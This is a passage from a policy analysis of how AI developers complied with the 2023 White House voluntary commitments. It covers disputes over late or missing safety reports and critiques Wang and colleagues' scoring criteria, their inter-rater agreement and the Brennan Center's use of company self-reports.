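Calling the model a preview is a weak defence, though. Google was offering it through AI Studio and Google Labs, making it widely available to US college students and advertising its lead on benchmarks. That is a public release by any normal standard. A model's danger does not depend on what the company calls it, and if previews did not count, a company could keep its best model in preview for a year without the commitments applying to it. The argument also implies that previews can't set the industry frontier, which would make it easier for the next company's model to exceed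 that frontier.

Bankston's complaint about the card's contents may be more serious than his complaint about the delay. He said the card lacked key results, such as details of red-teaming. He thought Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had the model. Google had already said that it tested before release, and if that is true, only the second explanation remains. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with a promise to report on "all" new significant releases. Publishing one report per model family would be too, if it replaced reports on later models in the family. Bankston warned that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

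As the dispute went on for months, it became harder to tell which promise people were arguing about. Nolan and Kahn had cited the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. *Open Letter Background Information*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the first Seoul commitment by reporting almost a month late. It alleged an explicit breach of a different Seoul commitment, on disclosing whether governments take part in testing. When British lawmakers took up the case that August, Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments and named the Seoul ones. A reviewer of the White House commitments can't apply a finding made under the Seoul text, because that text has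 its own exceptions, including one for sensitive commercial information.

The fairest reading of the White House text alone is that Google owed a report and supplied a thin one late. This conflicts with what the introduction led the public to expect, but it does not prove a breach of the sixth commitment, which is vague about when a report is due and what it must contain.

### GPT-4.1 and "not a frontier model"

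OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its card. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI justified this description by saying that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

Google accepted that a report was due but disputed the timing, whereas OpenAI denied that one was due at all, on a ground that closely matches the July clause. On the moving reading, OpenAI was probably right about the White House commitments, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already ahead of GPT-4.1 and o1 beat it on mathematics and science. The comparison with o3 was slightly premature, since the clause refers to "currently released" models and OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, but the result is the same without it.

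OpenAI was wrong about scope under the fixed reading. It said that GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4o "across the board", and GPT-4o was a successor to GPT-4. OpenAI would then have had to argue that the release was not "significant", which is difficult because it advertised the model as a leader in coding and was offering it to businesses as a replacement for GPT-4.5.

In May, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, defended the earlier decision. McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the model performed "at parity with GPT-4o" on standard safety evaluations and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". According to Windows Report's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT but drops an older model*, he added that the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models".

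Heidecke's argument is a reasonable way to set priorities. If a company has thoroughly tested a stronger model, a weaker one with the same kinds of input and output is unlikely to pose a new danger. But o3 had not been public for long, and a model can be weaker overall yet stronger at a skill that matters for safety. GPT-4.1 outperformed o1 on software repair, which is related to finding and exploiting flaws. Kahn and Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would have withheld the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the risks from the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

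If OpenAI had already run the standard evaluations, publishing the results would have taken little extra effort. It did start a public Safety Evaluations Hub that May, with scores from safety tests. This was an improvement for outsiders, although scores are only part of what a report under the sixth commitment should include.

### Similar disputes in 2026

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in two versions, Thinking and Pro. Pro is slower, costs much more, and is offered for the hardest tasks. The title of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author argued in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026) that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of dangerous work, including biological research, and that they could find no public safety tests of it. They saw the same gap with GPT-5.2 Pro in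 December 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduces that family's Instant and Thinking versions by name.

Readers of the post replied that Pro was probably not a separate model. It seems to run the Thinking model several times on the same question and choose the best answer. OpenAI had said that an earlier product, o3-pro, used "the same underlying model as o3" and that o3's system card therefore had the safety details. Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post and apologised for not looking into this sooner, but still recommended that outsiders test such systems quickly.

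The White House text slightly favours OpenAI's side of this argument. The headings of the first and sixth commitments refer to a "model or system", but the promises themselves concern "new models" and "model public releases", and running the same weights more times does not obviously create a new model. OpenAI's position would be harder to defend on safety grounds, because the company itself has accepted that the difference can matter. Its GPT-5 system card treated tests of the Thinking version as "strong proxies" for the Pro version, but OpenAI still ran biological tests on Pro separately, because the extra computing can raise scores and the model was already close to OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Miles Brundage, who had criticised the o3-pro release on the same point, said that a system card exists precisely because the model isn't the only thing that counts.

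In summer 2026, The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that Google had no public model competing at the top of the market. On the moving reading of the July clause, a company in that position has no models in scope, whatever it releases. Google DeepMind had still published the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) that May, for a model in its faster, cheaper line. A reviewer who counted this card as compliance would be crediting Google for something the commitment may not have required, though publishing the card was certainly better practice than publishing nothing.

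### Choosing one flagship per company

To simplify the scope, Wang and colleagues answered questions about a particular model by scoring each company on its flagship as of 31 December 2024, the model they judged most prominent or most capable. Their choices included Gemini 1.0 for Google, Phi-4 for Microsoft and AIP, a software platform, for Palantir.

They gave two reasons for this. The September clause refers to each company's "most advanced model" and the July clause names several flagships, and companies build most of their AI products on their flagships. The second reason is good. The first is weaker than it looks, because both clauses mention those models as the ones to beat. Neither clause covers them. The method still works in most cases, since a company's later flagship is usually stronger than its earlier one, but each of the three examples has a problem:

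- Google had introduced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 and the first Gemini 2.0 model that December, so Gemini 1.0 was a year old and out of date by the cut-off.
- Microsoft signed the July text, and Phi-4 did not pass the industry frontier. On the moving reading Microsoft had promised neither to red-team it nor to report on it.
- Palantir's AIP lets customers use language models with their own data. It is not itself a generative model, so strictly speaking neither scope clause reaches it.

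Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other models may be in scope. This matters most for the sixth commitment, in which the companies promised reports on "all" significant new releases. A company that reported on four of five significant releases would have broken that promise, but a reviewer who checked one at random would miss the breach four times out of five (own calculation). A reviewer who checked only the flagship would be even more likely to miss it, because a company is more likely to document the model that gets the most attention.

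In early 2025, for example, OpenAI published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini when it released them. It published a system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks after release, and it published none for GPT-4.1. A reviewer who checked only o3 would have found nothing wrong. These releases came after Wang and colleagues' cut-off, so they did not affect the scores.

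A better method would be to list every public release since a company signed, with the date of any report on it, and mark which releases each reading of the clause covers. This takes more work, but most of the information is public. The list would show whether the answer to whether a company complied depends on the reading, as it does for GPT-4.1, or is the same under every reading, as it is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

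### When the commitments end

The commitments are meant to expire once "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but the drafters didn't specify whose regulations. The July introduction mentions bipartisan legislation, which suggests an act of Congress, but a state or foreign law would also fit the wording. Two such laws may qualify. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

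California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both have a more definite scope than the commitments. SB 53, as enacted, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model of that size or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", so its developer has extra duties. The EU duties begin when the developer places the model on the European market, but much of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers, not to the public.

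These definitions would have settled parts of the 2025 disputes. Under SB 53, a claim that a model is "not a frontier model" would be about its training, not its benchmark scores or whether a rival has a better model. A report published three weeks after deployment would be late. Calling a release a "preview" would probably not exempt it, because deployment means making a model available for others to use. However, the law excepts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and a company might try to fit a preview under that exception. One weakness of a computing threshold is that developers often keep the figure secret. The threshold may also miss systems such as GPT-5.4 Pro, if the only change is how many times the same model runs.

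Neither law is likely to have ended the commitments. SB 53 overlaps with them on safety testing, protecting weights and public reports, but it does not require bounties, marking AI-generated images or research on climate change and cancer. It also places no duties on a signatory that trains no model of the required size, so nothing has replaced the commitments for a company like Palantir. The EU rules are broader but bind companies only for what they offer in Europe. The companies described the commitments as remaining in effect together, which weakens the argument that each one lapses separately as a law takes over its subject. Google DeepMind was also still defending its record on "public commitments" in late August 2025, after the EU rules had begun to apply.

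Even a law with a clear trigger leaves room for disputes over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law. OpenAI had published a safety report with the model, so the complaint concerned safeguards. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. According to Fortune (2026), it also conceded that the wording of its own safety framework was "ambiguous", and argued that the framework required extra safeguards only where a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods.

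## Turning vague sentences into pass-or-fail tests

A reviewer who knows which models count still needs to know what a company must show for each of them. Wang and colleagues drew 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, from the text of the commitments, then wrote a criterion for each one that defines what evidence earns a "yes". The indicators stay close to the text, while most of the researchers' own judgement went into the criteria, on which many verdicts depend.

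### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

Wang and colleagues describe each indicator as a verbatim excerpt from the commitments. They split the sixth commitment, on public reports, into seven indicators because it lists seven things a company should report. The commitments on information sharing, marking AI-generated content and research on societal risks became four indicators each. Those on red-teaming, model weights and society's greatest challenges became three each, and the one on bounties became two. They modelled this approach on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which had earlier scored AI developers on 100 indicators of openness.

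The researchers worked from excerpts of the commitments, which left some of the text untested. In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally" to five things, and the researchers made indicators from four of them. They dropped "working to proactively manage the risks of AI", presumably because almost any activity would satisfy it. A bigger gap is that no indicator covers research on avoiding bias and discrimination, which the commitment's heading includes. Adobe had published work on fairness in AI, but the scorers gave it no credit under "Advance AI safety research" because they did not regard fairness research as safety research. That definition is defensible, but it excludes work that the heading names.

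The first commitment's promise to disclose red-teaming procedures also has no indicator of its own. The closest indicator covers the results of adversarial testing, which the sixth commitment mentions separately. Amazon, Google and Meta described their testing methods but scored zero on this indicator because they had not published the results. Those scores are fair for the sixth commitment, but they do not show that the three companies hid their procedures.

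Wang and colleagues refined their criteria during scoring, as scorers found that they disagreed, and required publicly verifiable evidence in every case. They say the criteria reflect their own interpretation of the commitments' goals. For example, the criterion on sharing information with governments excludes Senate testimony because the company did not initiate it and it is not ongoing. Cohere and Stability AI had both taken part in a Senate forum on AI, so the scorers probably added this rule after seeing those cases.

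Refining criteria this way is sensible because nobody can foresee every kind of evidence that sixteen companies will offer. But by then the scorers may know which companies a new rule will help or hurt. The best protection is to rescore every company under the final wording, ideally with someone who has not seen the earlier scores.

### Why the scores are yes or no

Each company gets one point or none on each indicator. Wang and colleagues say they used this scoring to break the commitments into pieces small enough to judge, to make the initial scores less subjective by keeping the criteria narrow, and to let scorers concentrate on a single threshold. A scale from zero to five would have needed five thresholds for each indicator, and the White House text does not define any.

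The researchers accept that yes-or-no scores are "potentially reductive". For example, a zero can mean either that the scorers found no relevant documents or that they found some and judged them insufficient. Salesforce reported 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises but got zero on all three red-teaming indicators, the same as Palantir, for which the scorers found nothing.

Companies can also earn the same point for very different work. OpenAI earned the point for external red-teaming by setting up a standing network of outside experts. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned it by taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. IBM had hired another company to red-team its flagship model, Granite, but got no point because it did not explain how the testers worked.

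The difference between IBM's and Stability AI's scores is hard to defend. The companies promised to use independent experts for every major release in scope, and testers at a 2023 event cannot have worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the late-2024 model that the researchers chose as Stability AI's flagship. IBM's outside testers at least worked on the right model. IBM might have scored higher than Stability AI if the researchers had given partial credit, or if they had more strictly applied their own criterion, which requires a description of what the external red team did.

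Wang and colleagues reply to the general objection by saying that other people can combine many small yes-or-no scores into a finer measure. They also released a justification for every score, so anyone can rescore the companies under different criteria. This is a good answer, and the justifications are more useful than the scores. They also let readers catch mistakes. The entry for Amazon's external red-teaming reads "No relevant evidence found", but another entry notes that Amazon reported using external red-teaming. The stated reason is wrong, though Amazon may still deserve the zero because it might not have described the exercise in enough detail.

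### Three criteria compared with the text

The table sets three criteria beside the words in the White House's July text. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Words in the text | Criterion, in brief | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will "give significant attention" to five kinds of risk when designing their red-teaming | Red-teaming covers all the listed risks | Anthropic, OpenAI |
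| Reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", with an exception for what would be irresponsible to disclose | The company reports evaluations of severe risks, such as CBRN and child safety | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | The company names such a team and gives it enough resources and authority | Google, Inflection |

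The criterion for red-teaming is stricter than the text because it requires a test, and a company can give a subject significant attention without running one. Requiring the whole list follows the text, since the companies promised attention to every item. But the criterion ignores depth, which is what "significant" is about. A company would pass if it ran one quick test on each risk, but fail if it studied four of them for months and skipped the fifth.

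Google came close to passing. Its technical report on Gemini described red-teaming across a broad range of risks, but the scorers withheld the point because the report did not cover the effects of tool use and of interaction between systems. Amazon and Meta lost the point for the same gap and for not testing self-replication. Microsoft lost it because PyRIT, its red-teaming framework, did not include model autonomy and self-replication.

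Anthropic's pass is harder to explain. The justification cites red-teaming on national security, CBRN, and trust and safety, but doesn't mention self-replication or tool use. In a separate entry, the scorers note that Anthropic had published results on "autonomous replication", which covers self-replication if an evaluation counts as red-teaming. That entry doesn't mention tool use either, and Google lost its point for the same omission. Anthropic may well have tested tool use, but readers can't confirm that from the reasons given.

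The criterion is even stricter for the September signatories, who had promised this attention only "where relevant". The researchers quote the July wording for every company, so to pass, Stability AI would have had to red-team an image generator for help with chemical weapons.

The criterion for safety evaluations is also stricter than the text, and by a wider margin. The sixth commitment asks companies to report the evaluations they conducted but doesn't specify which ones to conduct. The researchers require published evaluations of severe risks and don't allow for the disclosure exception. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia lost the point as a result. Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety results for Phi-4 and Nemotron-4 340B, respectively, but neither included CBRN tests. Cohere also lost the point because it reported only on toxicity and bias.

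If Microsoft ran a CBRN test on Phi-4 and had good reason to keep the results private, it kept its promise but still scored zero. If it ran no such test, it had nothing to report under the sixth commitment, and any failure should count under the first. Nvidia lost points under both commitments partly because of the same missing CBRN tests.

There is a reasonable case for the stricter rule. Cohere earned the point for reporting on societal risks with its model's results on BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias in generated text. If toxicity and bias scores also counted as safety evaluations, a company could earn two points with one test. The drafters also named "dangerous capabilities" as an area that reports should include, so a report with only toxicity scores omits something they wanted. A better criterion would have kept the exception and required companies to say when they used it.

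The phrase "such as CBRN and child safety" in this criterion is also ambiguous. It could mean that either subject is enough or that both are necessary. The scorers seem to have treated CBRN as necessary, since they gave its absence as the reason for failing Microsoft and Nvidia. The researchers criticised the White House's wording as vague, but their own criterion is ambiguous too, which shows how hard it is to write clear criteria.

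The two parts of the criterion for trust and safety teams differ in strictness. The requirement for a named team is stricter than the text, because a company could have the same work done under another name. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, Microsoft a responsible AI council and Cohere a Responsibility Council, but none earned the point. The requirement for resources or authority is closer to the ordinary meaning of "empowering", since a team with neither is not empowered in any useful sense, though it is still stricter than the weakest reading of "commit generally".

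Wang and colleagues state this criterion in two ways. In the main text, they look for adequate resources "and/or" authority, but in the appendix of criteria they require "sufficient resources and authority". The difference could change the result. Google passed because its trust and safety team conducts ethics reviews and impact assessments before a product launches, and Inflection passed because it authorised its team to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. These facts show authority but little about staff or budgets. If both resources and authority are required, it may be that no company should have passed.

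A fourth criterion, perhaps the strictest, tests the part of the eighth commitment about "helping citizens understand the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI. The researchers required a sustained programme covering all four subjects, and no company passed. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description mentioned understanding AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. Most readers would probably say such a fund helps citizens understand AI.

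### Credit despite contrary conduct

The researchers were much more generous on child protection. Their criterion calls for a company to work with organisations such as Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports of such abuse in the United States. It also mentions designing services and tools to reduce the risk of people misusing AI for child exploitation. Meta earned the point for partnering with both organisations.

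Wang and colleagues gave Meta this point while noting that end-to-end encryption on its platforms "prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation". Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so Meta cannot scan it for abuse. They generally credited a company for steps in line with a commitment even if it also acted against that commitment. They wanted a consistent baseline for all sixteen companies and described their standard as the minimum viable for public accountability.

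An advantage of the rule is that scorers don't have to decide how much harm cancels how much good, a question on which two scorers would rarely agree. Meta's encryption is also hard to score because the same commitment includes a promise to advance privacy, which encryption protects. A scorer who counted it against Meta on children would have reason to count it in Meta's favour on privacy. The encryption also concerns private messages between people, while the commitments concern AI.

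But under this rule, the point shows only that Meta did something to protect children, not whether its conduct as a whole protected them. A company can earn the point with little effort by joining a well-known partnership, whatever else it does. The rule also makes the scoring uneven. On child protection, one good step earned credit despite contrary conduct, while on red-teaming, one missing subject cancelled credit for all the others. The White House text gives some support for this difference, since "protecting children" is a general aim and the red-teaming risks are a list, but readers who see only the scores would not know that the two points mean different things.

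Child protection is also where the criterion narrows the text most. The criterion covers sexual abuse and exploitation but not, for instance, limits on young children's use of chatbots. A company that did excellent work on age limits but had no partnership with a group like Thorn would probably fail. Wang and colleagues doubt whether commitments this general are meaningful, partly because they found it hard to judge a company's practices as a whole.

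A reviewer could handle contrary conduct better by noting it next to the score instead of deducting points for it. The entry for Meta would then read "yes, with contrary conduct", followed by a sentence on encryption. This would take little extra work and let readers decide how much the encryption matters.

### How often two scorers agreed

Two of the four researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each and supporting each score with a source and a quotation. Their initial scores matched in 363 cases, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". Where the scores differed, all four researchers discussed the case and agreed on a final score. Wang and colleagues say a core source of the disagreements was the ambiguous wording of the commitments and doubts about how they apply to each company. Companies also differed in how much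 detail they published.

The scorers therefore disagreed on 117 judgements, an average of about seven of the 30 per company (own calculation). They were careful, worked on the same project and read the same documents. People outside the project would probably disagree more, at least until they had the finished criteria.

The figure of 75.6% also looks better than it is, because two people who answer yes-or-no questions at random will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two scorers, corrects for this:

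kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each scorer awarded a point. If both did so at the rate of the final scores, 53.3%, they would by chance both award the point in 0.533 × 0.533 = 28.4% of cases and both withhold it in 0.467 × 0.467 = 21.8%, so they would agree in about 50.2%. Kappa is then (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51 (own calculation).

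Statisticians usually call a kappa of 0.51 moderate. On the most common scale, "substantial" starts at 0.61. With 363 agreements out of 480, kappa cannot be higher than about 0.54, however often each scorer awarded points (own calculation). It could be lower if both awarded points much more or much less often than half the time. Wang and colleagues applied the word "substantial" to a plain percentage, so they did not misuse the scale, but a reader who knows the scale could easily be misled.

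Moderate agreement is understandable for a text this vague, and discussion among four people probably corrected many careless errors. But discussion can't remove an ambiguity in the text, so another group might reasonably settle on a different answer.

A high kappa shows that a criterion is clear, but not that it is fair. Two scorers who both require a team with "trust and safety" in its name will agree nearly every time, yet both may be wrong about what the companies promised. To find out if a criterion is fair, a reviewer has to compare it with the text of the commitments.

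An overall agreement rate also mixes easy questions with hard ones. All sixteen companies passed the indicator on reporting capabilities, so two scorers probably disagreed less about it than about "empowering". Agreement rates for each indicator would show which sentences of the White House text led to the most disagreement, which could help future drafters.

### How to write a defensible criterion

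A reviewer can avoid most of these problems with a modest amount of extra work:

1. Copy the whole sentence, with its qualifiers and exceptions, from the version that the company signed. A reviewer who quotes the July text for a September signatory leaves out limits that the company was entitled to rely on.
2. Write down the most lenient and the strictest reading that a fair person could defend, and what evidence would satisfy each.
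3. Choose a criterion and state whether it is stricter or looser than the words, and why. If it omits an exception, say so.
4. Decide which documents and dates count. Meta earned two points under the eighth commitment from sources dated 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children cites a source from 2019. Both companies signed in 2023. Older work can show that a company keeps its promise, but only if the work continued after it signed.
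5. Have two people score a few companies separately. Where they disagree, fix the wording, then rescore every company under the final version.
6. Publish the verdict under both readings wherever they differ.

On a lenient reading of the sentence on safety evaluations, a company passes if it publishes any safety evaluation of the model. On a strict reading, it must report evaluations of all the severe risks. A fair criterion between the two would require the company to list the severe-risk tests it ran and either give the results or explain why it is withholding them. A company that ran no such tests would have to say so.

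Microsoft's report on Phi-4 passes on the lenient reading and fails on the strict one, so the record should show both results. It would pass under the intermediate criterion only if Microsoft had also stated whether it tested for CBRN risks. Adobe fails on every reading because the scorers found no published safety evaluations for it, so its failure is much better supported than Microsoft's score of zero.

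## Weighing what companies say about themselves

A criterion sets out what evidence would be enough, but for most of the commitments the main evidence available is a self-report, the company's own statement about what it has done. Self-reports range from one sentence in a press release to long documents full of test results. A reviewer who gives them all the same weight will reward the companies that write the most.

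### Five grades of evidence

A reviewer can grade each claim by how much the company has given others to check. The examples in the table come from replies that signatories sent the Brennan Center in January 2025. The center published the emails as one file, which begins with Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025).

| Grade | What the reviewer has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | A statement that the company does something | Amazon did "extensive in-house testing" of its Nova models |
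| 2. Described procedure | An account of how the company does it | Inflection encrypts its model weights and gives access only to staff who undergo extra background checks |
| 3. Published document | Something the work produced, which anyone can read | Google has model cards and technical reports for models such as Gemini 1.5 |
| 4. Reported results | What the tests found | OpenAI's system card for its o1 model includes results from outside red-teaming |
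| 5. Outside confirmation | A statement from someone else who was in a position to know | A US government agency announced its own agreement to work with OpenAI on testing |

An assertion has some value because a company that puts a claim in writing risks embarrassment, or worse, if someone shows that it is false. But with the first two grades, readers have to take the company's word for everything. A document at least shows that the work produced something, and results let readers compare models or notice that a test is missing. Length alone doesn't raise the grade, so a forty-page policy on how a company intends to test its models is still a described procedure.

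Outside confirmation covers only what the outsider examined. Amazon told the Brennan Center that its cloud business had an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate is evidence of how Amazon manages AI, but it doesn't show that anyone red-teamed a particular model or restricted access to its weights. A reviewer therefore has to check both how strong the evidence is and whether it concerns what the company promised, because companies often offer evidence that doesn't.

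The highest grade a company can reasonably reach depends on the commitment. Anyone can check for watermarking by generating an image and looking for a mark. But a general description may be the most a company can safely publish about how it protects model weights, unless it lets in an auditor.

### What Amazon and Google told the Brennan Center

On 18 December 2024, the Brennan Center asked each company what "specific actions" it had taken. It invited links to public documents and said a reply addressing each numbered commitment in turn would be helpful. Six signatories answered about the White House commitments: Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI. Microsoft's reply covered only the elections accord, although the center had asked about both agreements.

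Amazon sent a general statement, while Google answered under eight numbered headings. The table sorts what each company offered by commitment.

| Commitment | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | In-house tests of Nova; test methods developed with unnamed companies | Continuing tests of its frontier models; a new red team for content risks; a fund for outside research |
| 2. Information sharing | Membership of industry groups; part in a government initiative on AI security | The Seoul commitments; joint guidance and benchmarks; tools for a public research programme |
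| 3. Model weights | Nothing specific | A general security framework; an industry coalition on secure AI |
| 4. Rewards for reporting flaws | Encouragement to report flaws, including in AI | Wider reward programmes |
| 5. Marking AI content | Watermarks on Nova's images and video; provenance data on images | Watermarks on several kinds of content; disclosure rules for election adverts and YouTube |
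| 6. Public reports | Nothing | Model cards and technical reports, by name |
| 7. Societal risks | Nothing specific | Research papers; tools for developers; grants to professors |
| 8. Society's challenges | Nothing | AlphaFold 3, weather forecasting and other projects |

Amazon's strongest claims are about marking content. It named two products, Nova Canvas for images and Nova Reel for video, and specified which kind of mark each one adds. Anyone with access to Canvas could make an image and look for the provenance data. Amazon also wrote that it had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for deception by models. This is evidence that outsiders helped design the tests, but not that they ran any, and Amazon gave no results.

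Amazon wrote a good deal about security in its reply, but most of it concerns customers' data. It explained that customers can encrypt their data with their own keys and connect to Nova without exposing traffic to the internet. These protections have no bearing on whether an Amazon employee could steal the model's weights.

A reviewer who relied only on the email would also have scored Amazon too low. Amazon didn't mention any public reports in it, but Wang and colleagues found a technical report and service cards for Nova and gave Amazon six of the seven points for public reporting. The email may have lacked detail because staff were away, as a colleague had blamed "multiple unexpected absences" for the late reply.

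Google's numbered answer is more useful, partly because readers can more easily see where the evidence doesn't fit the heading. Its first item under red-teaming is the AI Safety Fund, which the founding members of an industry group and several philanthropists set up with $10 million for independent researchers. The fund may lead to better tests, but paying for research on testing is different from testing one's own models. Google makes the relevant claim further down, where it says it holds "ongoing red teaming for our frontier models" on misuse, societal risks and national security. It named these subjects but didn't say what the tests found or, in this reply, whether independent experts tested its models.

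Under information sharing, Google cited its signature on the 2024 Seoul commitments, but signing new commitments doesn't show that it kept the earlier ones. The joint guidance and benchmarks show that Google works with others on safety and would support a claim about developing shared standards. None of the items describes Google privately telling another company or a government about a new danger.

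The answer on model weights is the weakest match. Google wrote that it develops and stores its models on its own infrastructure, "where we can apply our Secure AI Framework". The word "can" only means that Google is able to apply the framework, though it probably does. Google also listed a cyber defence initiative and the Coalition for Secure AI, which it launched with other companies in July 2024 to share good practice. Under this heading, it did not mention a programme against insider threats or limits on who can access the weights. Wang and colleagues found better evidence in a different document and gave Google a point for access limits.

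For the sixth commitment, on public reporting, Google named documents that anyone can open. A self-report on this commitment needs to do only that, since readers can then judge the documents themselves.

### Admissions, dates and contradictions

In one of the other four replies, Inflection admitted that it did "not yet have a formal watermarking system" and that it planned to publish regular reports in future. Companies have little reason to invent failings, so an admission like this deserves more trust than a claim of success at the same grade.

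Inflection also wrote that it was "exploring ways" to have independent experts evaluate its models. In an earlier document, which Wang and colleagues cite, it had mentioned commissioning outside experts for red-teaming. Both statements could be true if the earlier work had stopped or had covered a different model, but the later one makes it hard to conclude that Inflection had a continuing programme of outside tests. A reviewer who read only one of the documents would have missed the apparent conflict.

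On model weights, by contrast, the direct request produced new evidence. Wang and colleagues had given Inflection no points for protecting its model weights, noting that it restricted access to data and code "but not model weights specifically". In its reply to the Brennan Center, Inflection described strict access controls for the weights. The reply arrived on 16 January 2025, about two weeks after Wang and colleagues' cut-off, so it could not have changed the score.

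Dates can help separate new work from old. Stability AI signed in September 2023 and wrote that it had set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024. If the date is right, the company did something new after signing, though the commitment may not have been the cause. OpenAI listed a grant programme that its non-profit had announced in May 2023, two months before the company signed. It acknowledged that several of its examples went beyond the scope of the commitments, so not all of them are evidence of compliance.

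Stability AI's representative also asked for a short call to give some "off record context" before sending the reply, and spoke with the Brennan Center. The call wasn't improper, but readers of the published emails can't know what the Brennan Center heard or whether it mattered.

### How the Brennan Center used the replies

The Brennan Center said in its request that it would report on progress under both agreements. The report it published on 13 February 2025 rated only the elections accord. The six companies' answers about the White House commitments therefore received no rating of their own, though they did affect the accord ratings.

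The raters looked at three chances companies had to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the center's own request. For each of the accord's eight pledges, they kept the company's highest rating from the three, so a company didn't have to repeat a full answer. But one generous rating therefore outweighs two strict ones, and mistakes tend to raise the result.

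In its rating sheet, the Brennan Center (2025) first rated Amazon's letter to Warner "Partially met" on three pledges. It raised two of those ratings to "Commitment met" based on Amazon's January email, one for technology to identify AI content and the other for assessing models for election risks. The email never mentioned elections. The raters may have found more in pages that it linked to, and according to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's report on Nova describes tests for political misinformation. The higher rating for assessing models may therefore be correct, but the email alone doesn't support it.

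Google's email earned "Commitment met" on all eight pledges. For five of them, the only evidence in the rating sheet is that Google cited its earlier progress update. One of the five was public education, where the raters had judged the update itself only "Partially met". The higher score didn't change Google's final rating, because its letter to Warner had already earned full marks. The raters also counted the AI Safety Fund as engagement with outside experts and civil society, a category that fits it better than red-teaming.

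The Brennan Center's top rating in its report is "commitment met per self-report", and its appendix explains that the center assumed good faith. The rating sheet shortens this to "Commitment met", and anyone who quotes that label alone presents a company's claim as a finding. For future accords, the center recommended that companies pay into a common fund for independent audits, overseen by a board of experts from universities and civil society. Such audits would supply the fifth grade of evidence, which the accord gave nobody the means to produce.

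### Claims that Wang and colleagues rejected

Wang and colleagues list eight signatories that had discussed how their own conduct related to the commitments. They did not take these statements at face value, and found that they were often vague and came without proof.

Meta claimed to have fulfilled the second commitment, on information sharing, by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted this material under the sixth commitment, on public reporting, and refused to count it again under the second. That seems right, since the second commitment would otherwise add almost nothing to the sixth. The decision had little effect on Meta's score, because the company still got the point for sharing with other companies by belonging to an industry group.

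Salesforce cited a bug bounty programme meant to prevent cyber threats that use AI. Salesforce got no point because it did not specify that researchers could report flaws in its own AI systems, and a programme with that aim could exclude those systems.

The researchers' notes on individual scores contain several other substitutions of this kind:

- IBM and Nvidia sell security services to clients, but neither clearly disclosed that it used them to protect its own models.
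- Meta stated an intention to detect insider threats without showing that it had started.
- Apple intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata but had provided no evidence of doing so.

In each case the company's statement could be true and still not answer the question. A reviewer can catch most of these statements by checking the verb's tense and what the verb applies to.

The researchers were less consistent about access to model weights. Cohere stated that it limited cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to authorised employees who needed them for their role. It got no point, because securing infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. Google got the point for controls limiting access to necessary personnel for business purposes, though the recorded reason doesn't mention weights either. Judging by the recorded reasons alone, the two companies received opposite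 scores for nearly the same evidence, but the underlying documents may differ more.

### Membership as a stand-in for conduct

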